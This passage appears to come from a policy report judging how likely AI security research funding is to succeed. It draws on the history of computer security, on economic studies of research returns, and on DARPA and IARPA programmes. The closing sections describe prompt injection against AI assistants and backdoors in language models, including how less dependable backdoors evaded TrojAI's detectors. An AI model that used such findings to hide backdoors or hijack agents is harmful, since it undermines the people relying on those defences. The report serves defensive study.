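Three of these nine programmes met their targets, but that fraction can't be used to estimate how often large research programmes succeed, because each programme was chosen for its outcome. If governments had run 1,000 programmes with public targets, a writer could pick six that missed and three that succeeded whether 700 had met their targets or only 50.

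Fame also skews the picture, because people remember programmes that made dramatic promises, and those promises are harder to keep. Few people would write a history of a programme that aimed to make a material 10% stronger and succeeded, or of one that narrowly missed its target. An important difference from AI security research is that none of the nine programmes had to defeat people who study a defence and plan a way around it, as computer security programmes do, although HIV does evolve.

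Case histories are also weak evidence of cause and effect, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the funding. Burton may be right that HIV research sped up the COVID-19 vaccines, but no one knows how long they would have taken without it. Perhaps other scientists would have made some of the same discoveries with ordinary grants a few years later. Or, without the large programmes, some of those scientists might never have entered the field.

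A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. The failure to develop an AIDS vaccine refutes the idea that enough money will solve any medical problem, and the contribution of AIDS vaccine research to COVID-19 vaccines refutes the idea that research is worthless if it misses its target. Estimating how often research is worthwhile requires a sample that nobody chose for its results. Statistical studies of the returns to research are at least designed to use such a sample.

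## Earlier research on dependable software and computer security

Computer security research is the closest precedent for the work that AI Forge will fund, because it also has to cope with human attackers. The US government has paid for such research since the 1960s. Researchers have invented some techniques that work extremely well, but most computers are still easy to attack, often because software makers took decades to adopt those techniques or never did.

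### From a NATO conference to the Orange Book

In October 1968 the NATO Science Committee sponsored a conference in Garmisch, Germany, about problems with large software projects. One participant, J. W. Graham, said that programmers worked the way the Wright brothers built aeroplanes, pushing the finished thing off a cliff and starting again after it crashed. Not much has changed, according to a Manning book that quotes the remark. Naur and Randell (1969) edited the proceedings under the title *Software Engineering*. Randell (1996) recalled in *The 1968/69 NATO Software Engineering Reports* that the organisers chose the phrase to provoke, since hardly anyone thought of programming as engineering.

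In the usual story, which Haigh (2010) retells in *Dijkstra's Crisis*, the participants were shocked to find that they all had the same problems, and agreed that there was a "software crisis". Hellige (2006) thinks the organisers greatly exaggerated the crisis and presented it together with their own solutions.

A later retrospective, *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, reports that packaged software, an industry that didn't exist in 1968, has been very successful, but that some large custom-built systems still fail in much the same ways as they did then. One likely reason is that a company can spread the cost of finding a program's faults across millions of customers, while a government that orders a single tax system can't.

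Security researchers had a narrower goal. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted computers that could hold secret files while people without clearance used the same machine. In 1972 an expert panel led by James Anderson proposed building these computers around a security kernel, a small core program that checks every request for data and is simple enough to analyse completely. The panel estimated that not having such computers cost $100 million a year (Lipner, 2015, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*).

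In 1983 the Defense Department published criteria, known as the Orange Book, for grading the security of commercial products. For a C2 grade, a system had to let users control who could read their files and had to keep a record of what users did. From B1 upwards, it also had to enforce secrecy labels that users couldn't override. The top grade, A1, required a mathematical proof that the system's design obeyed a formal security policy, but not a proof that the code followed the design.

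Officials expected companies to start at C2 and soon move up, because they thought customers would want the higher grades. Few companies did. Lipner's figures show 76 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998, some of them for new versions of the same product. Only 15 were at B2 or above, including four at A1.

The VAX security kernel was a technical success that never reached the market. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then a leading computer maker, conceived it in 1981, had a prototype by 1984 and began full tests with outside users in late 1989. The tests went well, and the developers were confident of an A1 grade. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled it in 1990 because DEC expected too few customers.

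By then the kernel ran on hardware that was slower and more expensive than DEC's newest machines. The kernel didn't support Ethernet, a standard way to connect office computers, and it was designed for many people sharing one machine when customers were moving to their own workstations. Export controls would also have limited foreign sales. Aiming for a high grade caused some of these problems, because proof and evaluation took years while ordinary products kept improving.

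The approach had technical weaknesses too. In a naval experiment with secure email, a system that enforced the secrecy rules strictly was almost unusable. When independent researchers began hunting for flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, the officially evaluated products did no better than the others. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, although it may have pushed companies to build in basic access controls.

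*Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) defends the older work, arguing that Multics, an operating system from the 1960s and 1970s, was more secure than the systems in use in 2002. Schell helped create the Orange Book, so he has a stake in the argument. But he and Lipner could both be right. Sixty of the 76 evaluations were at C2 or B1, so the poor record of evaluated products is weak evidence about the few systems built to the highest grades.

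### Ten-year goals that nobody met

In November 2003 about fifty experts met in Virginia, with NSF funding, to choose goals for the next decade of security research. The Computing Research Association's *Four Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing* (2006) sets out those goals. The group wanted to stop the growth in the number of new software flaws reported each year, which had passed 4,000 in 2002. Twenty years later the surviving participants reviewed the results, which DeMillo and Spafford (2025) summarise in *Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing at 20*.

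| Goal | Deadline | Participants' view in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate epidemics of viruses, worms, spam and attacks that flood websites with traffic | 2014 | Missed, though defences have improved |
| Make new critical systems, such as voting and health records, trustworthy | None for the goal as a whole | Missed |
| Measure computer security risk as well as banks measure financial risk | Ten years | Little progress even after twenty |
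| Give ordinary users security they can understand and control | None | Some progress, but the goal now looks further away |

The group set a good test for the first goal, comparing success to the eradication of smallpox, after which there were no more natural outbreaks. The goal had still not been met in May 2017, three years after the deadline, when the WannaCry worm infected hundreds of thousands of computers and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments.

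The participants had estimated that solving all four problems would cost $400–600 million over ten years. DeMillo and Spafford, who chaired the meeting, now call $600 million a "woeful underestimate" for the first goal alone. No single programme received that sum to pursue the goals, so the episode is a better test of the experts' foresight than of what funding can achieve. But federal agencies were spending several hundred million dollars a year on cybersecurity research by the 2010s, and the goals still weren't met.

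The experts had treated epidemics as a problem that could be solved once and for all. They didn't foresee cryptocurrency, which made ransoms easy to collect, or a market in ready-made attack software. One version of the second goal was an electronic system that would count the votes in a national election with 100% accuracy by November 2008. An American election consists of thousands of separate contests under different state and local rules, so the goal made little sense however good the software was.

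Still, the research helped. Encryption now protects most web traffic, and engineers increasingly design systems on the assumption that an attacker will get into some part of them. This approach is more modest and realistic than aiming for immunity from attack.

### Proving that code is correct

Testing tries a program on some inputs, while formal verification proves mathematically that the program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do, on every input. Specifications can be hard to write correctly. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post by the computer scientist Gernot Heiser on the blog microkerneldude, gives the example of a program that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification requires only a list of the same length in increasing order, a program that ignores the numbers it is given and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on will pass. Requiring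 every number in the result to come from the original list still isn't enough, because the program could turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1.

Heiser helped to build seL4, the best-known verified program. It is a microkernel, a minimal version of the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe the work in *seL4*:

1. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do in response to every request.
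2. They built a working prototype, which a tool translated into a detailed design that their proof software could handle.
3. They rewrote the prototype by hand in C, a fast language that programmers often use for operating systems.
4. They proved that the design follows the specification and that the C code follows the design.

So if the team's assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash, get stuck in an endless loop or lose control to a program that sends it a malformed request. Ordinary use had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the team began checking it in earnest, and the team found another 144 during verification.

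The kernel has 8,700 lines of C. Designing and writing it took about 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20, of which 11 went into the proof itself and 9 into reusable tools. At 1,700 working hours a year, that is roughly 25 minutes to write each line and two hours to prove it, or four hours including the tools. Klein and colleagues estimate that conventional certification to a high security level costs $10,000 a line, but their group's website, Trustworthy Systems, gives a figure of $1,000. The proof was probably cheaper than even the lower figure, since all 20 person-years come to about $460 a line if each costs $200,000.

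Larger programs are much harder to verify. Heiser cites research finding that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the specification, so a specification ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much proof. Splitting a system into $k$ independent parts would help. If the whole specification has length $S$, the total work falls from $S^2$ to

$$k\left(\frac{S}{k}\right)^2=\frac{S^2}{k}$$

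Heiser warns that this is oversimplified, and that almost everything in seL4 depends on everything else. Changes also take a lot of work to verify. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but took a person-year to re-verify. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, so verification should take less labour, but someone still has to decide what the specification should be.

The 2009 proof also did not cover the hardware, the compiler (the program that turns C into machine instructions), the start-up code or 600 lines of low-level code, all of which Klein and colleagues assumed worked correctly. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that a proof about C code does not address. These attacks steal data by exploiting the way processors predict what a program will do next.

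DARPA tested these methods on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran for about five years from 2012. At the start, a team of professional attackers took over all four test vehicles after a month's work on each, according to AFCEA, a defence technology association. Researchers then rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter, replacing about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines (DARPA, 2025). They used seL4 to keep the parts of the system separate and wrote other components in languages that rule out certain kinds of error, but they didn't prove every line correct. Fisher, who ran the programme, writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that Boeing engineers then applied the tools to Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself.

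In the final test, the attackers had Little Bird's source code and design documents, and two test pilots were on board. The attackers used malicious camera software and an infected USB stick plugged in during maintenance. They compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect the aircraft's safe operation, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019). On the quadcopter, attackers could still interrupt the camera but couldn't reach the flight controls or encryption keys, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017).

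This result is impressive because the attackers had every advantage and lives depended on the defence. DARPA also says that nobody has hacked the system since, but this is weak evidence unless skilled attackers have kept trying. Even correct software can fly an aircraft to the wrong place if someone sends it a false GPS signal.

DARPA later named HACMS its most influential programme from a decade earlier, according to the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026). The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* describes using similar methods on a ground vehicle, where attackers who got in couldn't make the vehicle do anything its operator hadn't approved. These are good signs of adoption, but most software, including most military software, still has no such proof.

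### Fifty years to fix one kind of error

Memory-safe programming languages take much less work to use than full proofs, and they automatically prevent programs from writing past the end of the memory set aside for data. In C, a program that sets aside space for 100 characters may accept 200 and write the extra 100 over whatever comes next in memory. An attacker can choose those extra characters so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions. The Morris worm, which disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, spread partly this way.

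James Anderson's panel had already called for better programming languages in its report to the Air Force, as Perrine notes. Some languages of the 1960s checked for this error, but the checks slowed programs down. Operating system developers mostly chose C and its successor C++. Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, does most of the checking before the program runs, so it is safe and fast.

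Google began using Rust in Android, its phone operating system, a few years later. According to the company, memory-safety errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 35% in 2022 and 24% in 2024, and the share fell below 20% in 2025. The number of these errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share didn't fall just because other flaws became more common. Google did this by writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages, while programmers gradually found and fixed the errors in the old code. It did not rewrite most of the old code.

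About half a century therefore passed between the panel's advice and a large drop in the problem on a major product. Some of that time was needed for research, since Rust's designers drew on decades of academic work on how to guarantee safety without losing speed. But a government that had judged the work by its outcome after ten or even thirty years would have called it a failure.

### Who pays when security fails

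In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as a lack of technical protections. One of his examples was fraud at cash machines. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong, while British banks could usually leave the customer with the loss. British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud, because staff who didn't have to take complaints seriously grew careless.

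Software companies had similar reasons to neglect security. The first product to win many users often dominates its market, so companies have an incentive to ship early and fix the flaws later. Buyers can't easily tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they won't pay extra for security. And the owner of an infected computer may hardly notice if criminals use it to attack somebody else.

Anderson's argument explains a lot about the VAX kernel and the slow spread of memory-safe languages. It also fits what happened at Microsoft, which made security a priority in 2002 after damaging worms and complaints from large customers. But incentives can't explain everything, because the 2003 experts also lacked a good way to measure risk, and even a company that wanted to verify a modern operating system, with its tens of millions of lines of code, couldn't have done so at a reasonable price.

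Where good techniques already exist, making software companies liable for some of the harm might do more than another research grant.

### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025, asked teams to build AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source software. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of these, more than three-quarters of the total, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. The average cost per task was about $152. DARPA required the finalists to release their systems for anyone to use, and offered further prize money for getting them into critical software.

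The competition met its technical goal, and AI tools were soon finding flaws on a far larger scale. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI.

That is about 25 times the 2002 figure that the grand challenges group hoped to hold down. The count also rises when people look harder for flaws, so software isn't necessarily 25 times less secure. But the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number they exploit has probably about doubled as well.

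Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone fixes it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports on VulnCheck's review of the AI company Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers but that weren't marked as fixed. Some of those may have been fixed without anyone updating the list, and others were recent. But many open-source maintainers are volunteers, who have no more time to fix flaws when AI finds thousands more of them.

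Ross Anderson's 2001 paper includes a calculation that helps to show when finding more flaws would be enough. Suppose a program has a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. The chance of finding any particular flaw in $h$ hours is

$$p=1-e^{-h/10^9}$$

An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one flaw. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so the attacker's flaw will almost certainly still work.

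If AI lets both sides test a hundred times as much, the defender finds 63% of the flaws. The attacker finds about 100, of which the defender has missed about 37, so the attacker is much better off than before. If both sides test a thousand times as much, the defender finds nearly everything, and the attacker has only about a 5% chance of finding even one flaw that the defender has missed. On these assumptions, AI makes security worse before it makes it much better. The improvement also depends on the defender fixing every flaw it finds, which defenders are far from doing now.

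### How much of this applies to AI

The methods that protected Little Bird should help with AI agents, because they limit the damage an untrusted component can do, whether that component is camera software or an AI model. For example, if the surrounding software lets an email assistant read messages and draft replies but not send them, a malicious email can't make it forward invoices to a stranger. In April 2026 the National Academies held a meeting, at NSF's request, partly on how to adapt established practices like this to AI. Preventing the theft of model weights is also mostly ordinary computer security.

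These limits make an assistant less useful. If it can't send email, its owner may soon give it permission to. Strict secrecy rules similarly made the Navy's experimental email system almost unusable.

The precedent applies much less well to the model itself. Heiser needed several conditions to specify a sorting program, and nobody knows how to write a complete set for "give sound medical advice" or "ignore instructions that the user wouldn't want followed". Even with such a specification, researchers would have no lines of code to check against it, because the model's behaviour comes from its weights. They can prove some narrow properties of some models, but nothing close to what Klein and colleagues proved about seL4.

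Repairing an AI model also differs from repairing conventional software. A programmer can often fix a memory error by changing a few lines and then test that the error is gone, but a developer who trains a model to refuse one attack may find that a reworded version still works, or that the model now refuses harmless requests.

Better defences may be easier to deploy for AI than for other software. Moving software makers away from C took decades, and even a finished security update has to reach millions of separate machines. A few companies run many of the most widely used AI models on their own servers, so they could give a better defence to all their customers within days. Models whose weights anyone can download lack this advantage, because the developer can't update copies already on other people's computers.

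## Statistical studies of the returns to public research

On average, public research seems to pay back several times its cost. The economists who found this counted failures as well as successes, but they measured the return in patents, productivity and income, not in solved problems.

### Winners and losers near the funding line

Agencies don't hand out research money at random. Suppose NIH doubles its funding for one kind of cancer research because scientists have just made a breakthrough there. New drugs would probably have followed even without the extra money, so crediting them all to the funding would overstate its effect. Simply comparing firms that won grants with firms that didn't has the same flaw, because the winners were probably better to begin with.

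One solution is to compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) did this for more than 4,500 small firms that applied for Energy Department grants between 1995 and 2013. In a typical competition, about eleven firms applied and one or two won. Officials ranked the firms without knowing how many awards there would be. The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser should therefore be similar, and any later difference between them is probably due to the grant.

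A first grant of up to $150,000 raised a firm's revenue by about 15%, its number of employees by about 19%, and its later patents, weighted by citations, by about 250%. The patent figure is shaky, since Research Money's *Using research findings to design a better SBIR for Canada* gives Howell's estimate as at least 30%. The grant also roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital, according to Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*. An earlier draft, Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, reported an increase from 10% to 19%. Santoleri et al. used the same method on European grants to small firms and found private returns comparable to the American ones. They also found that firms that received only an official mark of quality, without money, did no better afterwards.

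Howell found that larger follow-up grants of up to $1 million had no clear effect on jobs or revenue, and increased patents much less per dollar than the first grants did. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of this research, gives a likely reason. Almost 40% of the firms that won a first grant never applied for a second, and many of these had already raised venture capital, so the larger grants went to a weaker group.

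A study of Air Force research contracts, described in the same summary, is more relevant to AI Forge. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force usually asked for something very specific, such as a coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also held open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt a firm's technology, but winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on adoption, patents or venture capital. DARPA's fifteen challenges are much broader than a request for a coating, so AI Forge falls somewhere between the two designs. The result suggests that DARPA should let applicants define the problem as well as the solution.

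These comparisons may overstate or understate the benefit to society. Some of a winner's extra revenue may come from rivals, in which case society gains less than the firm does. Benefits can also spread to firms that received no grant, and Cohen et al. (2026) report evidence that the Energy Department grants stimulate related innovation at other firms. Howell also had no data on whether anyone used the firms' technologies.

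### Where medical research money leads

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses the cutoff for NIH grants to study whole areas of medical research. NIH committees score grant applications, and each institute funds them in order until its money runs out. The researchers looked at applications within 25 places of that cutoff. If an area had ten applications that close, about five would be expected to win. An area where seven won received a windfall, mostly by luck. Past and future windfalls didn't predict an area's current funding, which supports the idea that they were random.

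An extra $10 million for a research area led to about 2.7 more patents by private firms. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from roughly zero to 5.3. Very few of the patents were for drugs that reached late-stage trials or approval, about 0.08 for every $10 million, or one for about every $130 million.

More than half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one NIH intended the money for. This is good for patients in general, but less good for a sponsor who has promised to cure a particular disease.

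Azoulay and colleagues estimate that each NIH dollar led to about $2.34 in drug sales, but they decline to give a rate of return. Sales don't measure the benefit to patients, and valuing individual patents involves a lot of guesswork.

### Effects on the whole economy

Some benefits of research reach firms that have never heard of the original grant. To capture these, *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) studies how American productivity changed after Congress raised or cut research budgets. Productivity here means how much businesses produce from a given amount of labour and capital.

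Fieldhouse and Mertens found 257 large budget changes at five agencies between 1947 and 2019, and read budget documents, speeches and newspapers to learn the reasons for each. They excluded 46 changes that responded to short-term economic conditions, such as extra money in a stimulus package, because a recession might itself affect later productivity. Most of the others had long-term aims, such as reaching the Moon. Fieldhouse and Mertens then estimated what happened to productivity over the fifteen years after a change, controlling for earlier trends.

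For non-defence research, nothing much happened for several years. Productivity then rose slowly. An increase in funding big enough to enlarge the government's total stock of research by 1% raised productivity by about 0.2% after eight to fifteen years. Part of that gain came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that states and cities built in the meantime. Without it, the direct effect of a 1% larger stock was about 0.11%. Since the stock is worth about 6% of GDP, each extra dollar of it adds roughly

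$$\frac{0.11}{0.06}\approx \$1.80$$

to GDP per year. Fieldhouse and Mertens's full range is $1.40 to $2.10, or a return of 140–210%. Research loses value as it ages, by about 16% a year on the official estimate. Allowing for that, and discounting future income at 7% a year, they calculate that a dollar spent on research eventually adds about $7.40 to GDP.

These estimates are less certain than they look. An earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D* gave a range of 150–300%. Their precision also depends heavily on the space race. When Fieldhouse and Mertens leave out all changes to NASA's budget, the estimated effect stays about the same size but becomes much less certain.

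Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting productivity gain from defence research, although their estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. They suggest that the results of defence research spread less because much of it is secret and because more of the money goes to developing products than to basic science. The finding could be bad news for AI Forge, which DARPA leads, but AI Forge's open-source licences make it look more like civilian research in how openly it shares results.

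### A simple formula for the social return

*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) estimates the returns to research without tracing its benefits. If a country stopped all research for one year and then carried on as before, it would save a year's research spending but would always be one year behind where it would have been. If research is the source of all growth in income per person, the country's income per person would be lower by one year's growth in every future year.

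Let $g$ be the growth rate, $r$ the discount rate, and $x/y$ research spending as a share of GDP. The value of being $g$ richer for ever is $g/r$, so the benefit per dollar of research is

$$\rho=\frac{g/r}{x/y}=\frac{0.018/0.05}{0.027}\approx 13.3$$

For the United States, Jones and Summers use growth of 1.8% a year, a discount rate of 5%, and public and private research spending of 2.7% of GDP. The calculation includes failed projects because their costs are part of the 2.7%.

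The result of $13.30 per dollar is too high if research takes time to produce benefits. To correct for a delay of $D$ years, Jones and Summers multiply this figure by $e^{-0.05D}$. They consider 6.5 years a reasonable average delay, assuming three years for product development, six for applied research and twenty for basic research.

The result is also too high if growth has other sources. A faster chip is useful only once someone has paid to build it into machines, so part of the resulting growth is due to investment in equipment. The table shows how each correction alone changes the $13.30.

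| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Research pays off at once and causes all growth | $13.30 |
| Venture capital counts as a research cost | $12.00 |
| Average delay of 6.5 years | $9.60 |
| Net private investment counts as a cost | $5.30 |
| Average delay of 20 years | $4.90 |
| All investment that raises capital per worker counts as a cost | $4.00 |

Some growth may need no investment, as when workers find better ways to do their jobs. If half of all growth came this way, the return would fall from $4.00 per dollar to $2.00, which is still good. Other corrections raise the estimate. GDP leaves out most of the value of longer lives, and official statistics probably understate how much products have improved. Jones and Summers conclude that a cautious estimate is about $5 per dollar, and that $10 or even $20 is possible.

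The formula depends on the untestable assumption that growth would stop without research. Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that it also can't separate public research from private. Fieldhouse and Mertens do separate them, and their estimate of $7.40 falls within the range that Jones and Summers consider plausible. Since the two methods have different weaknesses, this agreement is some reason to believe that the average return is high.

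### A few projects produce most of the value

A high average return is compatible with most projects failing. Imagine a programme that funds 100 projects at $1 million each, with these results:

| Number of projects | Value of each | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | $0 | $0 |
| 9 | $2 million | $18 million |
| 1 | $482 million | $482 million |

The programme returns $500 million on $100 million, although nine out of ten projects produce nothing. Without its one big success, it would lose $82 million. If each project independently has a 1% chance of being a big success, the chance of having none is 37% in a programme of 100 projects, since $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$, and 82% in a programme of 20.

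Real returns are often nearly this uneven. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff (2000) examined eight datasets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The most valuable 10% in each dataset produced between 48% and 93% of the total value. Scherer and Harhoff argue that governments shouldn't judge a programme harshly for having many failures. They also warn that when returns are this uneven, the total is unpredictable even across a large number of projects.

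The best example in public research is *Energy Research at DOE: Was It Worth It?* (2001), a review by the National Academies' National Research Council of two decades of Energy Department research on energy efficiency and fossil fuels. It estimated that the efficiency programmes had cost about $7 billion and produced net economic benefits of about $30 billion. Most of the benefit came from three projects, on better refrigerator compressors, electronic controls for fluorescent lamps and window coatings that keep heat in, which together cost the department less than $20 million. By contrast, the department spent more than $2 billion on turning coal directly into liquid fuel, which had produced no economic benefit by the time of the review.

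The $30 billion is uncertain, because the committee had to guess what would have happened without the department. It generally assumed that industry would have introduced the same technology five years later. Government efficiency standards also helped sell the new refrigerators and lamps, so not all of the benefit came from research. But the three projects were so cheap that they would have been an excellent investment even if the committee had overstated their benefits a hundredfold.

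Projects like those three are very hard to identify in advance, so the department could not simply have funded only them. Jones and Summers cite a study of a leading venture capital firm, where the partners' first scores for start-ups were almost no help in predicting which ones would make money. This is an argument for funding many projects, but it also means that even when the average return is respectable, it is hard to predict how any one project will turn out.

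### Is research getting less productive?

All these estimates come from past research, and the next dollar may produce less. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) make the best-known case for this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as the growth rate of whatever the research improves, divided by the effective number of researchers. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end of their study this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found that research productivity had also declined for crop yields and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

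The main objection is to how Bloom and his co-authors measure output. Suppose plant breeders add two bushels to the yield of an acre every year. That is a gain of 4% when the yield is 50 bushels, but only 2% when it reaches 100. By their measure the breeders have become half as productive, although they add as much grain as ever. Thomas Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that productivity in the whole economy does grow by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages.

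This objection is right about the measure, but it explains only a small part of the decline. If 23 times as many researchers together add the same amount each year as before, each adds a twenty-third as much.

A later study, *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), disputes the earlier study's explanation but not its calculations. Teresa Fort and colleagues followed American firms and their patents over 46 years. They found that patents per researcher had risen and that the link between patents and firms' growth had stayed fairly stable, while growth unrelated to patenting had weakened. If they are right, slow growth is a poor guide to whether scientists are running out of ideas. But patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms can file more of them without inventing more. Most of the data in both studies also come from before AI systems could do much research, and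 such systems may raise the output of each human researcher.

More research would still be a good investment even if research productivity fell steeply. Jones and Summers consider a case where doubling research effort would raise the output of new ideas by only 17%. An extra dollar spent on research would still return about $3.70, because later researchers build on each new idea. Falling productivity in old fields such as chip design also doesn't show that a young field like AI security has used up its easy discoveries.

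### High returns and unsolved problems

None of these studies measures how often research solves the problem it was meant to solve. The budget changes that Fieldhouse and Mertens study include the increase for Nixon's war on cancer. If cancer research helped create the biotechnology industry, it raised productivity whether or not it cured cancer.

AI security research could likewise earn a high return without making AI more secure. A grant for work on prompt injection might train twenty excellent engineers who go on to build better software for hospitals. If the public got back $7 for every dollar, an economist would count the grant as a success, even if attackers could still hijack AI assistants as easily as before.

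The studies can also miss important benefits. If a new defence stops an attack that would have shut down a power grid, the grid keeps running as usual, which doesn't show up as growth or a patent. The economic return on security research could therefore look poor even when the research is working.

A government can learn a lot from these averages about whether to fund research in general, but to estimate its chances of stopping prompt injection, it needs evidence about that specific problem.

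## The record of AI reliability and security research so far

Four public programmes have worked on problems that AI Forge now takes up. DARPA ran two, IARPA (the research agency of the US intelligence services) ran one, and ARIA (a British agency for high-risk research) is still running the fourth. The programmes have produced useful tools and knowledge, but none has solved the problem it began with. In the wider field, the best AI models have become much harder to hijack, but agents are only slightly more reliable than they were two years ago.

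### Explanations and deceptive inputs

DARPA planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues describe its goal as helping users understand, trust and manage AI systems (*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Gunning and Aha specify that the trust should be appropriate (*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*). Trust is appropriate if users rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

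The results only partly met this goal. In the programme's user studies, people preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and complicated explanations could make them do worse. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), a study outside the programme, reported a bigger problem, which was that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether or not it was correct.

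Some explanations also had little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image a model supposedly relied on. Some highlighted nearly the same parts even after the researchers replaced much of what the model had learned with random numbers. DARPA released the programme's software as an open toolkit, but five years later AI Forge still lists practical explanation tools for operators as an unsolved challenge.

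DARPA announced its next programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), in 2019. Defences at the time protected a model only against particular known attacks, and DARPA (2019) wanted a new generation of defences. DARPA's *GARD*, the programme's web page, sets the goal of developing defences against broad categories of attack and a theory of why models are vulnerable. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, the programme's last year, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

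GARD's researchers built a public testbed called Armory, where anyone can try a defence against many known attacks. They also released a set of test images and some sample defences for other researchers to practise on. Their best-known product is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library, though DARPA (2021) acknowledges that it began outside the programme and that GARD's job was to develop it further.

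DARPA gave some of these tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which can pass them on to the rest of the military, and that is a good start on adoption. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, called GARD's defences state of the art, but the agency's page has no figures for how well they work. The record of such defences, described below, suggests that the state of the art was still weak.

### Finding hidden backdoors

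IARPA announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The original aim was to detect backdoors in finished models. Organisations often get a model from someone else and never see its training data, so they need a way to inspect the model itself. The extension added a second aim, to remove backdoors without damaging the model.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, describe an unusually strict test:

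1. Government and university testers trained sets of models, some clean and some with backdoors.
2. Research teams practised on some of the models, knowing which were which.
3. The teams handed in their detectors as sealed software.
4. The testers ran the detectors on models that the teams had never seen, and published the scores.

The main score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

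Two kinds of detector did well. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast, but it worked less well as models grew. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to reconstruct the trigger. It takes much more computing, but it was arguably the most successful method, especially in the later rounds with larger models.

In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1. The official test used only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less dependable backdoors, scores fell, in the worst case to about chance. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker may accept a backdoor that works only sometimes,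 so a perfect score on the official test could give false confidence.

The detectors had other weaknesses. Teams tuned them to each round, and small changes in how the testers had trained the models could cause errors. Methods for image models needed a lot of work before they were useful for language models. Detectors also raised false alarms about clean models that had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, though some of these alarms were useful because attackers could exploit the shortcuts.

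Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. Reese and colleagues report that the teams' methods can reduce the threat, but that defenders can't be sure a treated model is free of backdoors. They call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem.

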